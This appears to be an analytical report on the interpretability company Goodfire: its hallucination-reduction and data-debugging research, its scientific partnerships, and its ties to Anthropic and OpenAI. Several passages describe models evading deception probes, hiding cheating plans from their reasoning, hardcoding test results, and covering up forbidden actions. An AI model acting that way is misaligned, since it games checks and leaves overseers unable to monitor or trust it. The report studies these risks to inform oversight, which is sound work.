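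The probes caught only 56% of the trained model's false claims. About 85% of the claims they flagged were false. Of the false claims they caught, the model corrected 22%, properly retracted 36%, and mishandled the other 42%.

#### Side effects and cost

Goodfire's *Understand and debug your AI model* advertises "no degradation in standard benchmarks". The researchers ran ten benchmarks, and the table shows six of them. On the other four, the trained model matched the original or scored up to 0.4 points higher.

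| Benchmark | Original Gemma | After RLFR |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 69.2 | 67.2 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 26.3 | 27.3 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 72.3 | 73.0 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 23.3 | 23.0 |
| BBH (varied reasoning) | 55.4 | 55.2 |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 83.8 | 83.6 |

"Little degradation" would be more accurate, because the full MMLU test has about 14,000 questions and a two-point drop on that many is hard to attribute to chance. Most customers would still accept the drop in return for fewer false claims. The MATH result offers limited reassurance. The model scored 23.3 in this set-up, whereas Google reports 83.8 for the same model, and a test that picks up so little of a model's ability could easily miss some damage to it.

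The researchers also checked that the model hadn't simply become evasive. The trained model made 63.4 factual claims per answer, compared with 63.6 before training. With corrections inserted, the figure was 59.1. Gemini compared 1,000 pairs of answers and preferred the trained model's answer 50.9% of the time. In rare cases, repeated corrections turned an answer into nonsense.

Prasad and colleagues spent about $3,818 on computing rewards for the first 300 steps and estimate that using Gemini with web search would have cost about $344,064, or 90 times as much. The $3,818 doesn't include the one-off cost of having Gemini label the probes' training data. As with Rakuten's filter, the ratio depends on which judge is used for comparison, and Gemini with web search is expensive.

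Gemma itself would be a much cheaper judge, but when the researchers had it choose among 256 of its own corrections, it was right nearly 15 percentage points less often than the probes. As at Rakuten, the activations evidently held information that was missing from the model's answers. However, the test compares ways of choosing an answer, not ways of training a model. A prospective customer would also want to see how Gemma performs after ordinary training on the same budget, for example with a small judge fine-tuned on the same Gemini labels.

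### Finding the faults in Olmo's training data

RLFR starts with a known problem, while Goodfire's other main study looks for unnoticed problems in *preference data*. Each example in this data contains a prompt, a preferred response and a rejected one. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common training method, adjusts the model's weights to make the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one.

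Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, studied Dolci, which has about 260,000 of these pairs. Ai2 publishes the data along with its training recipes and intermediate versions of its models, so the researchers could change one part of the process and compare the results with Ai2's official models. Ai2 described the project in September 2026, but the researchers used public material, so the project is not evidence that Ai2 pays for Goodfire's tools.

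The researchers took a model that had not yet gone through DPO, ran it on both responses in each pair and recorded the active SAE features. They then grouped related features and similar examples, and calculated for each combination:

Δ = average difference inside the group − average difference outside it

The "difference" is how much more often the features appear in the preferred response than in the rejected one. Suppose refusal features have an average difference of −0.5 when a prompt presents a harmful request as fiction, and −0.1 elsewhere. Then Δ is −0.4, and the researchers would predict that DPO will make the model refuse such requests less often.

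They tested the predictions by training Llama 3.1 8B on the data. Across groups of features, the predictions accounted for about 90% of the variation in what changed (R² of 0.9). Predictions tied to particular kinds of prompt were less accurate, with an R² of 0.58, partly because such prompts often make up only about 0.1% of the data.

An R² of 0.9 is impressive, but some agreement is inevitable, since DPO is designed to make models write more like the preferred responses. The researchers also tested the predictions on prompts from Dolci itself. A cheaper alternative would be to have a language model read the pairs and list what they teach. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* argues that a language model would have to guess what Goodfire can measure, but it gives no figures comparing the two.

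The method found effects few people would have looked for. DPO on Dolci made models better in general but more willing to comply with harmful requests, and the researchers traced this willingness partly to pairs in which the preferred response went along with a fictional framing. The model also began to invent web links on sensitive topics and to flatter users who asked pseudo-profound questions about physics. One group of examples consisted of fan fiction in which characters pass gas in a pond and kill the fish. The preferred responses contained the scene in detail, and the rejected ones were refusals.

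#### Repairing what the study found

Bhalla and colleagues tried four kinds of repair: removing examples, inoculation prompting, steering the model during training, and *reward shaping*. Reward shaping subtracts a penalty for the unwanted concept:

new reward = old reward − λ × concept score

The concept score comes from a probe or a feature, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Adding the term instead of subtracting it encourages the concept.

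| Problem | Result of the best repair |
|---|---|
| Complying with harmful requests | More refusals, with much of the gain in general ability kept, across four models of 7 to 70 billion parameters |
| Heavy formatting, such as bold text and emojis | Close to the level before DPO, but repairs aimed at one kind often reduced the others too |
| Invented links | A statistically significant but partial reduction |
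| Flattery about physics | No statistically significant reduction |
| Unwanted fan fiction | No statistically significant reduction |
| Recognising which benchmark a question came from | No statistically significant reduction |

Of the repairs tested for harmful requests, reward shaping was the most consistent, while inoculation prompting, which McGrath had praised, gave no consistent improvement. In an artificial test, the researchers altered 5% of the data to make models talk about goblins. Goblins then appeared in about half of the answers to one set of prompts, and several repairs greatly reduced these mentions. Reward shaping could also make a model more playful with little loss to its other abilities, which might appeal to a company that wants its assistant to have a particular voice.

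The researchers think the narrow problems are hard to fix because they overlap with other things the model learns. In the fan fiction case, they removed the offending pairs with a simple text search, but training still strengthened the behaviour. They later found a much larger group of similar stories in data from an earlier stage of training.

*Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* reports a similar difficulty with data from that earlier stage of Olmo 3's training. Many behaviours came back even when the researchers trained only on a narrow slice of the data, such as coding examples. Refusal was the main exception, which fits Goodfire's results, since its clearest success was also with harmful requests. If this pattern holds, customers can expect Silico to be better at diagnosing problems than at fixing them. Goodfire says its first priority is to broaden the range of problems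 it can fix.

The study also suggests a better use for SAEs than Ember's, because Google DeepMind still rates them highly for this kind of discovery.

### The objection to training on internal signals

Many AI safety researchers object to using interpretability in training at all. The day after McGrath's essay appeared, the LessWrong question *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability* asked whether Goodfire was using "The Most Forbidden Technique".

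The case is strongest for deception. A deception probe is informative because the model hasn't been trained to avoid triggering it. Once the reward depends on the probe, training can raise the reward by making the model honest, or by changing how it deceives so that the probe no longer responds. The probe's readings would be the same either way. Developers would see measured deception fall and trust the model with more important work, even though they could no longer rely on the probe to detect deception.

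OpenAI has observed something similar in models' written reasoning. According to Nathan Labenz, host of The Cognitive Revolution, penalising a model for planning to cheat reduced the cheating at first. With more training, the cheating returned, but the plans no longer appeared in the reasoning.

A commenter on Nanda's *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026) points out that developers who train against bad behaviour can still check the chain of thought, and those who train against the chain of thought can still check the activations. If they train against the activations as well, they have nothing left to check. The commenter also expects labs to adopt any technique that improves their products unless someone has proved that it causes concealment.

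One reply to the LessWrong question argues that selecting lessons feature by feature is no safer than rewarding a low probe score, because developers can't interpret every part of a network, so the pressure to learn moves to the parts they don't understand.

### Goodfire's reply

McGrath agrees that the simplest version fails. If training can use the probe's gradient, it can calculate precisely how to change the activations to evade the probe. RLFR doesn't use the gradient and gives the model only a score for its text. The probe also runs on a frozen copy of the model, so changing the model's own activations can't improve the score. McGrath thinks this made not hallucinating easier to learn than evading the probe.

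The results support him in this case. After training, the reward probes chose corrections about equally well from the trained model's activations and from the frozen copy's, although the researchers made this comparison on only one run. Gemini with web search provided a check that didn't depend on the probes. McGrath told The Cognitive Revolution that when the team trained for too long, the model became incoherent before the reward signal failed.

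Goodfire also accepts limits on where to use these methods. McGrath said in the same interview that nobody should use them on a frontier model yet. Balsam advised against using them to make a model less deceptive and thought that some uses might never be acceptable.

Nanda supports the research but is not sure that labs should ever use its results. He argues that all training rewards some imperfect stand-in for good behaviour, and that nobody has shown internal signals to be worse than others. Even if training breaks one probe, other probes and tools might still work. Interpretability has also not yet been shown to work as a final check, so developers may be protecting something less valuable than they assume. He worries more about retraining the probe periodically during training, because this pushes the model towards activations that no probe can read.

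### The evidence on each side

The most relevant independent study is *The Obfuscation Atlas* (2026), from the safety research organisation FAR.AI. It trained models against deception probes on coding tasks where they could cheat by writing the expected test results into their programs. Some models stayed honest, especially when the penalty for deception and the limit on drift from their original behaviour were both strong. Others kept cheating but wrote text that got past the probe, typically by including a justification for the cheat. Some models' activations also changed so that the probe no longer detected deception, but this happened with or without the penalty.

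These results expose a gap in Goodfire's defence. A frozen copy protects against changes in the trained model's activations, but it still reads text the trained model writes, so a persuasive excuse could still mislead it. For hallucinations, the equivalent would be a convincing false correction. Gemini could catch that by looking up the facts, but it can't use a search engine to establish whether a model is being honest about its motives.

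Goodfire's own study of preference data also found a problem with steering during training. Bhalla and colleagues tried to strengthen refusals by steering the model away from refusal while it trained on the preferred responses, so that it would have to compensate by learning refusal more strongly. After training, the steering direction had less effect on the model, and a direction recalculated from the trained model was also weaker than normal, though by less. They concluded that the model had an incentive to work around the intervention. Steering towards refusal on the rejected responses instead preserved the direction better. This approach follows McGrath's principle of removing the reason to learn.

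The risk therefore depends on both the training method and the behavior it targets. Training on internal signals looks reasonable for hallucinations, formatting or tone, where developers can check the result without looking inside the model. It is much riskier for deception, where the internal signal may be their only good evidence.

### Selling training and audits together

This distinction leaves Goodfire a sizeable market for training tools, since most companies that adapt open-weight models want better answers in their own field. Nanda suggests that these companies are the natural customers. In *TheManxLoiner's Shortform*, a LessWrong discussion, McGrath said that leading labs were "highly unlikely" to be among Goodfire's main customers, but he would not rule them out, partly because Goodfire might sell them monitors, which he considers almost certainly harmless.

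The conflict arises when Goodfire helps to train a model and then checks the same model, and its platform is designed to do both. If an engineer uses a set of SAE features to shape the reward, a clean reading from those features is weak evidence that the model is safe. Balsam points out that Goodfire would damage its own monitoring products if it made models unreadable. But a monitor that has stopped working gives much the same readings as one that has found no problems, so this gives the company an incentive to be careful only if someone measures the damage.

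McGrath proposes using one set of tools in training and another in testing. The training tools have to run constantly, so they must be methods that take little compute, such as SAEs. A final test happens once, so it can use slower methods, such as agents that spend a long time investigating a model. He acknowledges that this separation is untested and would be weaker if all the tools relied on the same assumptions about how networks represent information.

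A buyer would also need to know which tools Goodfire had used in training, but the company keeps some of its methods secret. Accountants faced a comparable problem, and since 2002 US law has barred them from selling many consulting services to the public companies they audit. Goodfire could voluntarily adopt a similar rule and let someone else audit any model it had helped train, though it would lose some revenue.

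Trust in Goodfire as an auditor also depends on whether its staff can speak freely. A critic in the LessWrong discussion said the company had asked employees to sign non-disparagement agreements, some of them secret. McGrath declined to go into detail but said the company's default paperwork no longer included them.

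## Research partnerships in biology, medicine and materials

Goodfire's work on scientific models mostly avoids this conflict, because its partners want to learn about biology or materials, and nobody relies on a probe to certify that these models are honest. The commercial idea is that a network trained on enough scientific data may have learned regularities that scientists don't know, and that interpretability can turn these into usable knowledge. Goodfire calls this "model-to-human knowledge transfer" and cites McGrath's work on AlphaZero's chess concepts as the first proof of concept.

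Prompting is also a weaker alternative to interpretability for scientific models than for language models, because researchers can't question a DNA model in English about the patterns it has learned.

Whether customers will pay depends on the results. Rediscovering known biology is a good test of a method because researchers can check the answer, but it is worth little to a customer. A new finding is worth more, and far more if doctors can use it, though most never reach that stage.

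### Arc Institute and Evo 2

Evo 2, from the non-profit research organisation Arc Institute, is roughly a language model for DNA. It learned to predict the next letter in a DNA sequence by training on about 9 trillion letters from bacteria, plants, animals and other organisms. The largest version has 40 billion parameters.

Goodfire's *Interpreting Evo 2* describes how the company trained an SAE on layer 26 of the 7-billion-parameter version of Evo 2, using an even mix of genomes from simple cells such as bacteria and from complex organisms. Some features marked the stretches of DNA that encode proteins. Others marked the shapes that parts of those proteins fold into, although Evo 2 was trained only on DNA. In one region of the *E. coli* genome, these features lined up with the protein structure predicted by AlphaFold 3, a Google DeepMind model.

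Biologists already knew about all of these things. Goodfire and Arc confirmed many of the features by measuring how well they matched existing annotations, which can only confirm what someone has already annotated. The project went well as a test of SAEs. *Interpreting Genomic Language Models using Sparse Autoencoders* later found SAE features easier to interpret than Evo 2's raw activations in 42 of 55 evaluations on human DNA.

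Independent researchers have also tested how well one of the features detects prophages, which are stretches of viral DNA that have become part of a bacterium's genome. In *LAMBDA*, Lindsey, Pershing and colleagues (2026) tried it on 80 bacterial genomes with 386 verified prophages. It worked cleanly in some genomes and gave noisy or misplaced signals in others. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, it averaged 0.636, against 0.680 for an ordinary classifier trained on Evo 2's activations and about 0.79 for geNomad, the best tool in the comparison. Coming so close to a trained classifier is impressive for a feature found without labels, but geNomad is still the better choice for microbiologists looking for prophages.

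In August 2025, Goodfire reported that Evo 2's activations also reflect how species are related. Closely related species produce similar activations, and in a suitable 10-dimensional projection the correlation with evolutionary distance was 0.98. Jake Yukich and a collaborator tried to reproduce this in four and a half days on a single graphics processor. In *(Re)Finding A Phylogenetic Manifold In Evo2* (2026), they report the same general pattern but a correlation of only 0.504. They suspect the correlation was lower because their set of species was less balanced than Goodfire's, which Goodfire had not specified. However, they measured the correlation on the same species they had used to fit the projection, which normally raises it, while Goodfire held out whole branches of the evolutionary tree. The pattern is probably real, but its strength is uncertain.

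Goodfire's larger hope was to steer Evo 2 into designing new DNA. In 2025 it reported "early signs of life" but found steering Evo 2 considerably harder than steering a language model. The laboratory successes reported in Arc Institute's *Evo 2*, a review of the model's first year, came from other methods. To design viruses that infect bacteria, researchers fine-tuned the model on similar viruses, and 16 of the 285 designs they tested worked. To control how accessible a stretch of DNA is inside a cell, they paired Evo 2 with separate predictive models. Arc also cites a study in which Evo 2 learned from examples placed in its input.

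Arc has made Evo 2 fully open, and Goodfire has released *Evo 2 Layer 26 Mixed*, the SAE behind the findings, for anyone to download. *Nature* published the Evo 2 paper in 2026, and its many authors include all three of Goodfire's founders.

### Prima Mente and the Alzheimer's biomarkers

Goodfire's best claim to a new discovery comes from its work with Prima Mente, a company that builds AI models of brain disease. In its Series B announcement, Goodfire called the result the first major finding in the natural sciences obtained by reverse-engineering a foundation model.

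Prima Mente trained its 7-billion-parameter model, Pleiades, on 1.9 trillion tokens of human DNA data. The data include methylation, chemical marks on DNA that help control which genes are active. Some of the data came from cell-free DNA, short fragments that dying cells release into the blood. Because some of these fragments come from brain cells, a blood sample may carry traces of Alzheimer's disease.

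Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* describes how Prima Mente's researchers added a classifier that combines Pleiades' activations for a person's DNA fragments into a single prediction of whether that person has Alzheimer's. The training data came from 81 people in an Oxford University study. About half had a clinical diagnosis, and they were well matched with the healthy controls in age and sex. The test data came from 25 people in the separate OPTIMA cohort, who differed from the first group mainly in age and in how doctors had diagnosed them.

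GEN, a biotechnology magazine, reported an 89% success rate for Pleiades in detecting early Alzheimer's and Parkinson's, and 97% when researchers combined it with protein markers such as pTau-217. GEN did not define success, so these figures can't be compared directly with the ones below.

Prima Mente did not know which signals the classifier was using. According to Goodfire's *How we identified a novel class of biomarkers for Alzheimer’s detection*, the company had thousands of possible biomarkers and needed to choose which ones deserved laboratory time on the way to regulatory approval. Goodfire's researchers narrowed them down in four steps:

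1. They trained probes on Pleiades' last layer, which the classifier reads. The probes could recover a fragment's methylation and length accurately, but its position in the genome less well. This showed what information was available, but not what the classifier used.
2. They trained an SAE on the same layer and applied gradient attribution, which estimates how much the prediction would change if a feature became slightly stronger. Nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine correlated strongly with fragment length.
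3. They plotted the activations for fragments of different lengths and found a U-shaped curve with distinctive points at biologically meaningful lengths. In a cell, DNA winds around protein spools. About 147 letters fit around one spool, and 167 letters include the stretch that links it to the next.
4. They set Pleiades aside and built a simple classifier, a logistic regression, from fragment lengths alone. Seven measures of length in each of 354 regions of the genome gave 2,478 candidates. The researchers repeated the selection on 100 random resamples of the training group and kept the 11 candidates that came up in at least 90 of them.

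They then built similar classifiers from methylation and from estimates of which cell types the fragments came from, two signals that earlier studies had linked to Alzheimer's. The table shows each classifier's AUROC on the 25 people in the OPTIMA cohort. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Signals in the classifier | AUROC | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56–0.95 |
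| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29–0.79 |
| Cell type | 0.54 | 0.31–0.78 |
| Fragment length and cell type | 0.83 | 0.65–0.96 |
| Fragment length and methylation | 0.84 | 0.67–0.99 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66–0.97 |

The result is promising, but 25 people is a very small test. Suppose 12 of them had Alzheimer's and 13 did not. There would be 156 pairs of one patient and one control, and a score of 0.78 would mean the classifier ranked about 122 of them correctly. Each patient would belong to 13 pairs, so a single patient could move the score by as much as 0.08. The intervals for fragment length and methylation also overlap widely, so this test can't establish that fragment length is the better signal, though it may well be.

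Goodfire also ran the final classifier on data from people with Parkinson's disease, where it scored 0.51. The company says this may mean the signal is specific to Alzheimer's. The classifier may instead fail on a third set of blood samples, whatever the disease. Testing it on Alzheimer's samples collected and sequenced the same way as the Parkinson's samples would show which explanation is right.

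Fragment length could also reflect something other than disease, such as a difference in how staff handled the blood of patients and controls. The researchers reduced this risk by using rankings within each person and testing on a separate cohort, but Goodfire acknowledges it can't rule out confounders without laboratory work.

#### How new and how useful the finding is

Cancer researchers already use fragment length to detect tumours, but its systematic use for Alzheimer's appears to be new, and Goodfire's team had expected methylation to be the main signal. Someone who knew the cancer research might have tried fragment length on the same blood samples without interpreting a neural network, and the final classifier doesn't use one. Goodfire makes a narrower claim in its research post than in its funding announcement, describing interpretability as a tool for "hypothesis triage". A good lead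 is valuable when laboratory time is expensive, but one promising lead is little evidence of how often the method will produce them.

The biomarkers are a plausible new finding but far from clinical use. Doctors would need evidence from many more patients with more varied backgrounds, and evidence that fragment length adds information beyond the protein markers that laboratories can already measure in blood. Goodfire said in January 2026 that validation in larger cohorts was under way, but neither company appears to have published the results. Goodfire's sales page, *Life Sciences*, describes the classifier as validated on an independent cohort and better than earlier classes of biomarker, but does not mention how small the cohort was.

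Pleiades itself is closer to use with patients. GEN reported that a clinical study called SANDBOX was using it at 15 sites in the United Kingdom to help classify people with suspected neurodegenerative disease. Its article also credited Pleiades with showing that fragment patterns could be a new class of biomarker, and did not mention Goodfire. Goodfire may find it harder to win new customers if its discoveries appear under existing customers' names.

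### Mayo Clinic and EVEE

Everyone's DNA differs from the reference human genome in many places, and doctors often can't tell whether a particular difference, called a variant, causes disease. ClinVar, a public database, lists 4.2 million variants, roughly 2 million of them labeled "uncertain significance". A child with a suspected genetic condition may therefore go years without a diagnosis.

Goodfire and Mayo Clinic, an American non-profit hospital group, announced a collaboration on genomic medicine in September 2025. The collaboration's main product so far is the Evo Variant Effect Explorer (EVEE), a free website with a prediction for every variant in ClinVar. Goodfire's *Explaining 4.2 million genetic variants with state-of-the-art, interpretable predictions* describes the method. The researchers ran Evo 2 on each stretch of DNA with and without the variant and trained a probe on the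 difference in activations. Most such probes average the activations along the sequence, but this one also records which features occur together, so it can use a pattern's context.

The probe scored an AUROC of 0.997 on 839,000 variants that change a single letter, and 0.991 on short insertions and deletions, which it wasn't trained on. An overall score can make this task look easier than it is. *Genomic heterogeneity inflates the performance of variant pathogenicity predictions* (Lu, Lin and Brandes, 2026) attributes this to harmful variants being much more common in some parts of the genome than in others. Suppose that a test set contains 1,000 variants that cut a protein short, 95% of them harmful, and 1,000 that lie outside any gene, 5% of them harmful. A tool that looked only at the type of variant would score an AUROC of 0.95, but a doctor couldn't use it to tell which of two variants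 of the same type was harmful.

Goodfire reports that its probe also outperforms existing tools within separate types of variant, which answers much of this objection. But its lead may be narrow where competition is strongest. A technical note hosted by Goodfire describes an earlier test on 9,841 variants that each change one amino acid in a protein. Two established tools, AlphaMissense and REVEL, scored 0.963 and 0.949, higher than every newly trained probe. The note recommends describing the probes as competitive with such tools, not better. The earlier test was smaller and kept whole genes out of the training data, so it doesn't contradict EVEE's results. It does suggest that the choice of test set matters.

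ClinVar is also an imperfect test of prediction tools. Switzerland Omics (2026), a genomics site, points out that the experts who classify ClinVar's variants use some of the same evidence as the tools, so the two can agree and both be wrong. Laboratory measurements are a better check. EVEE's probe also worked on data from experiments that measured the effects of many mutations in four genes, including BRCA1 and BRCA2, in which some mutations greatly raise the risk of breast cancer.

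To explain a prediction, EVEE uses further probes that detect known biological elements, such as the sites where a cell cuts and joins its RNA. If a variant sharply changes a probe's output, it may disrupt the element that probe detects. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, then turns the list of likely disruptions into a paragraph. An LLM judge gave these explanations an average of 3.8 out of 5 on 154 well-studied variants, compared with 2.8 for explanations written without the probes.

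EVEE can therefore offer a new hypothesis about a patient's variant, but only in terms of mechanisms that biologists already know. Goodfire says that the predictions are not diagnoses and that experts need to review the explanations. Even if no doctor acts on a prediction directly, the site could help a researcher decide which uncertain variant to test next.

EVEE also has a powerful competitor in Google DeepMind's *AlphaGenome Atlas*, released in September 2026. It covers all 9 billion possible single-letter changes in the human genome, about 2,000 times as many variants as EVEE. Switzerland Omics notes that it breaks down what drove each score, so Google is competing on explanation as well as coverage. In one laboratory experiment on 796 variants, it predicted how cells would splice RNA slightly better than specialist tools did. Switzerland Omics still wants a much larger test on previously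 unstudied variants, which EVEE also needs.

### Radical AI and the search for materials

Radical AI is a startup that uses AI models and robotic laboratories to develop new materials. In Goodfire's *Partnering with Radical AI to Advance Materials Science with Interpretability*, the two companies said they would extract the physical and chemical principles that materials models had learned. The result they have published is closer to an engineering improvement than to a principle of that kind.

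They worked with MatterGen, a diffusion model that refines random noise step by step into a crystal, to propose materials with a band gap of 4–6 electronvolts. The band gap is the energy an electron needs before it can carry current, and it largely determines what a semiconductor can be used for. A viable candidate also had to be stable, different from the others in its batch and absent from the training data.

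The usual method is to fine-tune MatterGen to aim for a chosen property. Goodfire's *Using Self-Correcting Search to Accelerate Materials Discovery* reports that only 15% of the resulting candidates had the right band gap, falling to 6.5% when the researchers counted only viable materials. Pushing the model harder towards the target brought more candidates into range but made them more alike.

Goodfire's method, self-correcting search, uses a probe to predict the finished material's band gap from MatterGen's activations at each step. The software accepts any step that improves the predicted band gap and may also accept one that makes it worse, though the chance falls as the setback grows. Accepting some worse steps stops the search from getting stuck on the first promising design.

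The method produced 27–30% more viable candidates in the target range. If the baseline is 6.5%, that is about 83 to 85 per thousand instead of 65. The method also outperformed ordinary fine-tuning at every strength the researchers tried, so it did more than trade variety for accuracy.

A company could get a similar increase by running the original model about 30% longer, or somewhat more if later candidates repeat earlier ones, so self-correcting search is worth paying for only if it costs less than generating those extra candidates. Goodfire compared the methods at the same sampling settings but did not report computing time, and self-correcting search uses some of that time on steps it then rejects.

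Goodfire also checked the candidates with approximate calculations and did not report making any of them. This matters because a material that looks stable on a computer may be impossible to manufacture. Radical AI's chief executive, Joseph Krause, argues in the Latent Space podcast interview *The Self-Driving Lab* that the lasting advantage in materials comes from the laboratory, not the model. If he is right, a better search method would help Radical AI, but less than a better laboratory would.

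### Who pays and who owns the results

Goodfire has not disclosed a price for any of these projects. The table gives what is public about each arrangement.

| Partner | Arrangement | Who can use the result | What is undisclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arc Institute | Joint research with a non-profit | Anyone, since the model and the SAE are open | Whether either side paid |
| Prima Mente | Goodfire presents it as a customer | Prima Mente, which is developing the diagnostic; the method is public | The price and the rights to the biomarkers |
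| Mayo Clinic | Collaboration in which Mayo has a financial interest | Anyone can use EVEE | The form of that interest and any fees |
| Radical AI | Partnership between two startups | Radical AI; the method is public | Any fees and the rights to new materials |

Prima Mente is the partner most likely to have paid Goodfire. Goodfire presents the project as a customer story, lists its Ember platform as the service provided, and says its scientists worked inside Prima Mente's team. But the research post calls the same project a collaboration, and startups often offer early customers a discount or a free trial.

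When Goodfire announced its collaboration with Mayo Clinic, it disclosed that Mayo has a financial interest in the technology and will spend any revenue it receives on its non-profit work. That interest could be shares, royalties or a licence fee, so some money may go from Goodfire to Mayo. Because Mayo gains if the technology sells, its involvement is weaker evidence of demand than an ordinary purchase would be.

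These projects show that serious scientific organisations want to work with Goodfire, but not yet that such work can bring in a large income. Few organisations train their own scientific models, and those that do are often small. Prima Mente had a little over two dozen employees when GEN profiled it, and Radical AI had recently raised $55 million. Large drug companies have much bigger budgets, but none of these four partners is a large drug company.

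A share in a successful diagnostic or material could be worth much more than a research fee, but a biomarker usually takes years to reach the clinic, most candidates fail, and Goodfire has not said that it owns any part of the results. Databases can earn money sooner. Scientific American reports that drugmakers and other commercial users will have to license AlphaGenome Atlas, whereas Goodfire made EVEE free. Free access was a good way to build a reputation among researchers, but Goodfire would now find it hard to charge for EVEE, a similar product that covers far fewer variants.

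Model checks may sell better than discoveries. Prima Mente needed to know whether its classifier relied on biology or on a quirk of the data, and any company taking a medical model to a regulator is likely to face the same question. A discovery service is useful only when the model has learned something new, but a check helps even if the result is disappointing, because the customer can abandon a bad lead before spending money on laboratory work.

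## The large labs as investors, customers, rivals and bidders

Frontier labs can pay far more for interpretability than most companies that build scientific models, but they can also do the work themselves. Anthropic holds shares in Goodfire and competes with it in research. OpenAI considered buying Goodfire and has since agreed to let Goodfire's researchers study the internals of its models.

### Anthropic as an investor

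Anthropic invested in Goodfire's Series A in April 2025, although it already had one of the largest interpretability teams in the field. Dario Amodei said in Goodfire's announcement that mechanistic interpretability was among the best bets for turning black-box networks into systems people can understand and steer. A minority stake is a cheap way for Anthropic to benefit if an outside team finds something its own researchers miss.

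Menlo Ventures, which led the round, also has a separate fund with Anthropic, the Anthology Fund, set up in July 2024 to invest $100 million in young AI companies. Menlo supplies the money, while Anthropic offers the startups credits for its models and contact with its staff, so support from the fund doesn't make Anthropic a shareholder. Anthropic is a shareholder in Goodfire, however, as the Series A announcement lists it as an investor separately from Menlo.

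Neither Anthropic nor Goodfire has published the terms of Anthropic's stake. A board seat, a veto over a sale or a right to match another bidder's offer would matter much more here than the regular financial information investors often receive, because Anthropic could use any of them to influence whether a competitor buys Goodfire. There is no public evidence that it has any of these. Without one, a small shareholder generally can't stop a sale that the board and the holders of most of the shares support, and Anthropic would receive its part of the price.

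In August 2025, Goodfire and Anthropic also organised "Interpretability: the next 5 years", a meeting of academic and industry researchers. Christopher Potts of Stanford wrote a discussion paper for it, *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025). But neither company has announced that Anthropic buys Goodfire's products, and Anthropic has less and less reason to buy them.

### Anthropic's own monitors

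Anthropic's interpretability team now works on much the same problems that Goodfire's products address. The team originally aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact, but this has proved difficult. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that over the past year the team has moved towards research that should help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It still does some basic research on how models think and generalise. Google DeepMind's team announced a similar change a year earlier.

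One reason is that a model's written reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide to what the model is doing. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Models have also caused trouble outside tests. Lindsey mentions cyber exploits against real people and systems, and attempts to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators of such incidents want to know what the model was "thinking" when it acted, and they may not be able to learn this from the text it wrote.

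Some of the team's most promising tools translate a model's activations into ordinary sentences. A probe detects only what its developers trained it to detect, whereas a translation might reveal something nobody had thought to look for. Anthropic runs monitors based on these tools in production, though the team says they are not yet reliable enough to be the primary defence.

This is an encouraging sign of demand for Goodfire. If models write down less of their reasoning, an LLM judge that reads it becomes a weaker alternative to an activation monitor. Every developer of reasoning models has the same problem. But Anthropic is solving it with its own staff, as the in-house view predicts. It also has the weights, the production traffic and the records of past incidents, so an outside supplier would need a much better method to win its business.

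### OpenAI's talks with Goodfire

Two articles that The Information published on the same day in November 2026 are the only public sources on OpenAI's interest in buying Goodfire. That summer, OpenAI's staff were trying to understand how its AI had caused security breaches inside and outside the company, including the July break-in at Hugging Face. During that period, The Information reports, OpenAI's leaders spoke with Goodfire multiple times about a possible acquisition or partnership, and Altman took part. OpenAI explored a purchase at more than $5 billion, about four times Goodfire's February valuation.

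The $5 billion figure is roughly what OpenAI was prepared to consider paying, not an agreed price, because a company can explore a purchase without making a formal offer.

The reported reason the talks ended is secondhand. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read AI newsletter, linked to a social media post about The Information's story and wrote in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) that, according to the report, Goodfire turned OpenAI down because it thought it could be more valuable otherwise. This could mean that the founders expected to do more for AI safety as an independent company, or that they expected the company to be worth more later. Either reason would fit their public statements. Goodfire's legal form would also make it easier for directors to defend a refusal on grounds of mission.

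The timing suggests that OpenAI wanted help understanding its models' failures. It already had interpretability researchers, but it talked to Goodfire while it was investigating failures that it didn't understand. The Information reported that Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata, a former OpenAI researcher, which makes the approach look at least partly like an attempt to hire a research group. Proponents of the in-house view expect labs to treat a successful supplier this way. Goodfire's reported refusal is evidence against that view, since its founders evidently had enough confidence in the independent business to turn down a very large price.

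### The embedded assessment

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced that Goodfire and three non-commercial or safety-focused organisations would assess its models and safeguards from inside the company. Anthropic had earlier promised to give independent evaluators the same access as employees, and Altman had promised the same on 12 September. OpenAI presented the pilot as part of its commitments under the White House Accord, a set of voluntary promises that AI companies made to the US government in November.

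The pilot falls well short of Altman's promise. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes it as apparently much more restrictive, and Mowshowitz agrees. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says the non-profit's own terms are not comparable to "employee-level" access.

OpenAI says it gives assessors some of the resources its own researchers use, depending on what each assessment needs. These include model checkpoints (saved versions from different stages of training), source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with staff. The table compares the four assignments.

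| Assessor | Task | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Goodfire | Monitor and debug training runs, and help with alignment | Model internals, which its researchers analyse on Goodfire's own platform |
| METR | Look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that existing tests missed | Checkpoints, records of the model's attempts in training and evaluation, and monitoring records for that run |
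| Apollo Research | Find out whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Selected released and unreleased models, checkpoints, training data, flagged behaviour and staff who can explain them |
| Transluce | Judge how well OpenAI's alignment evaluations capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking | A handful of models, including at least one internal one, with raw chains of thought, selected evaluations and past transcripts |

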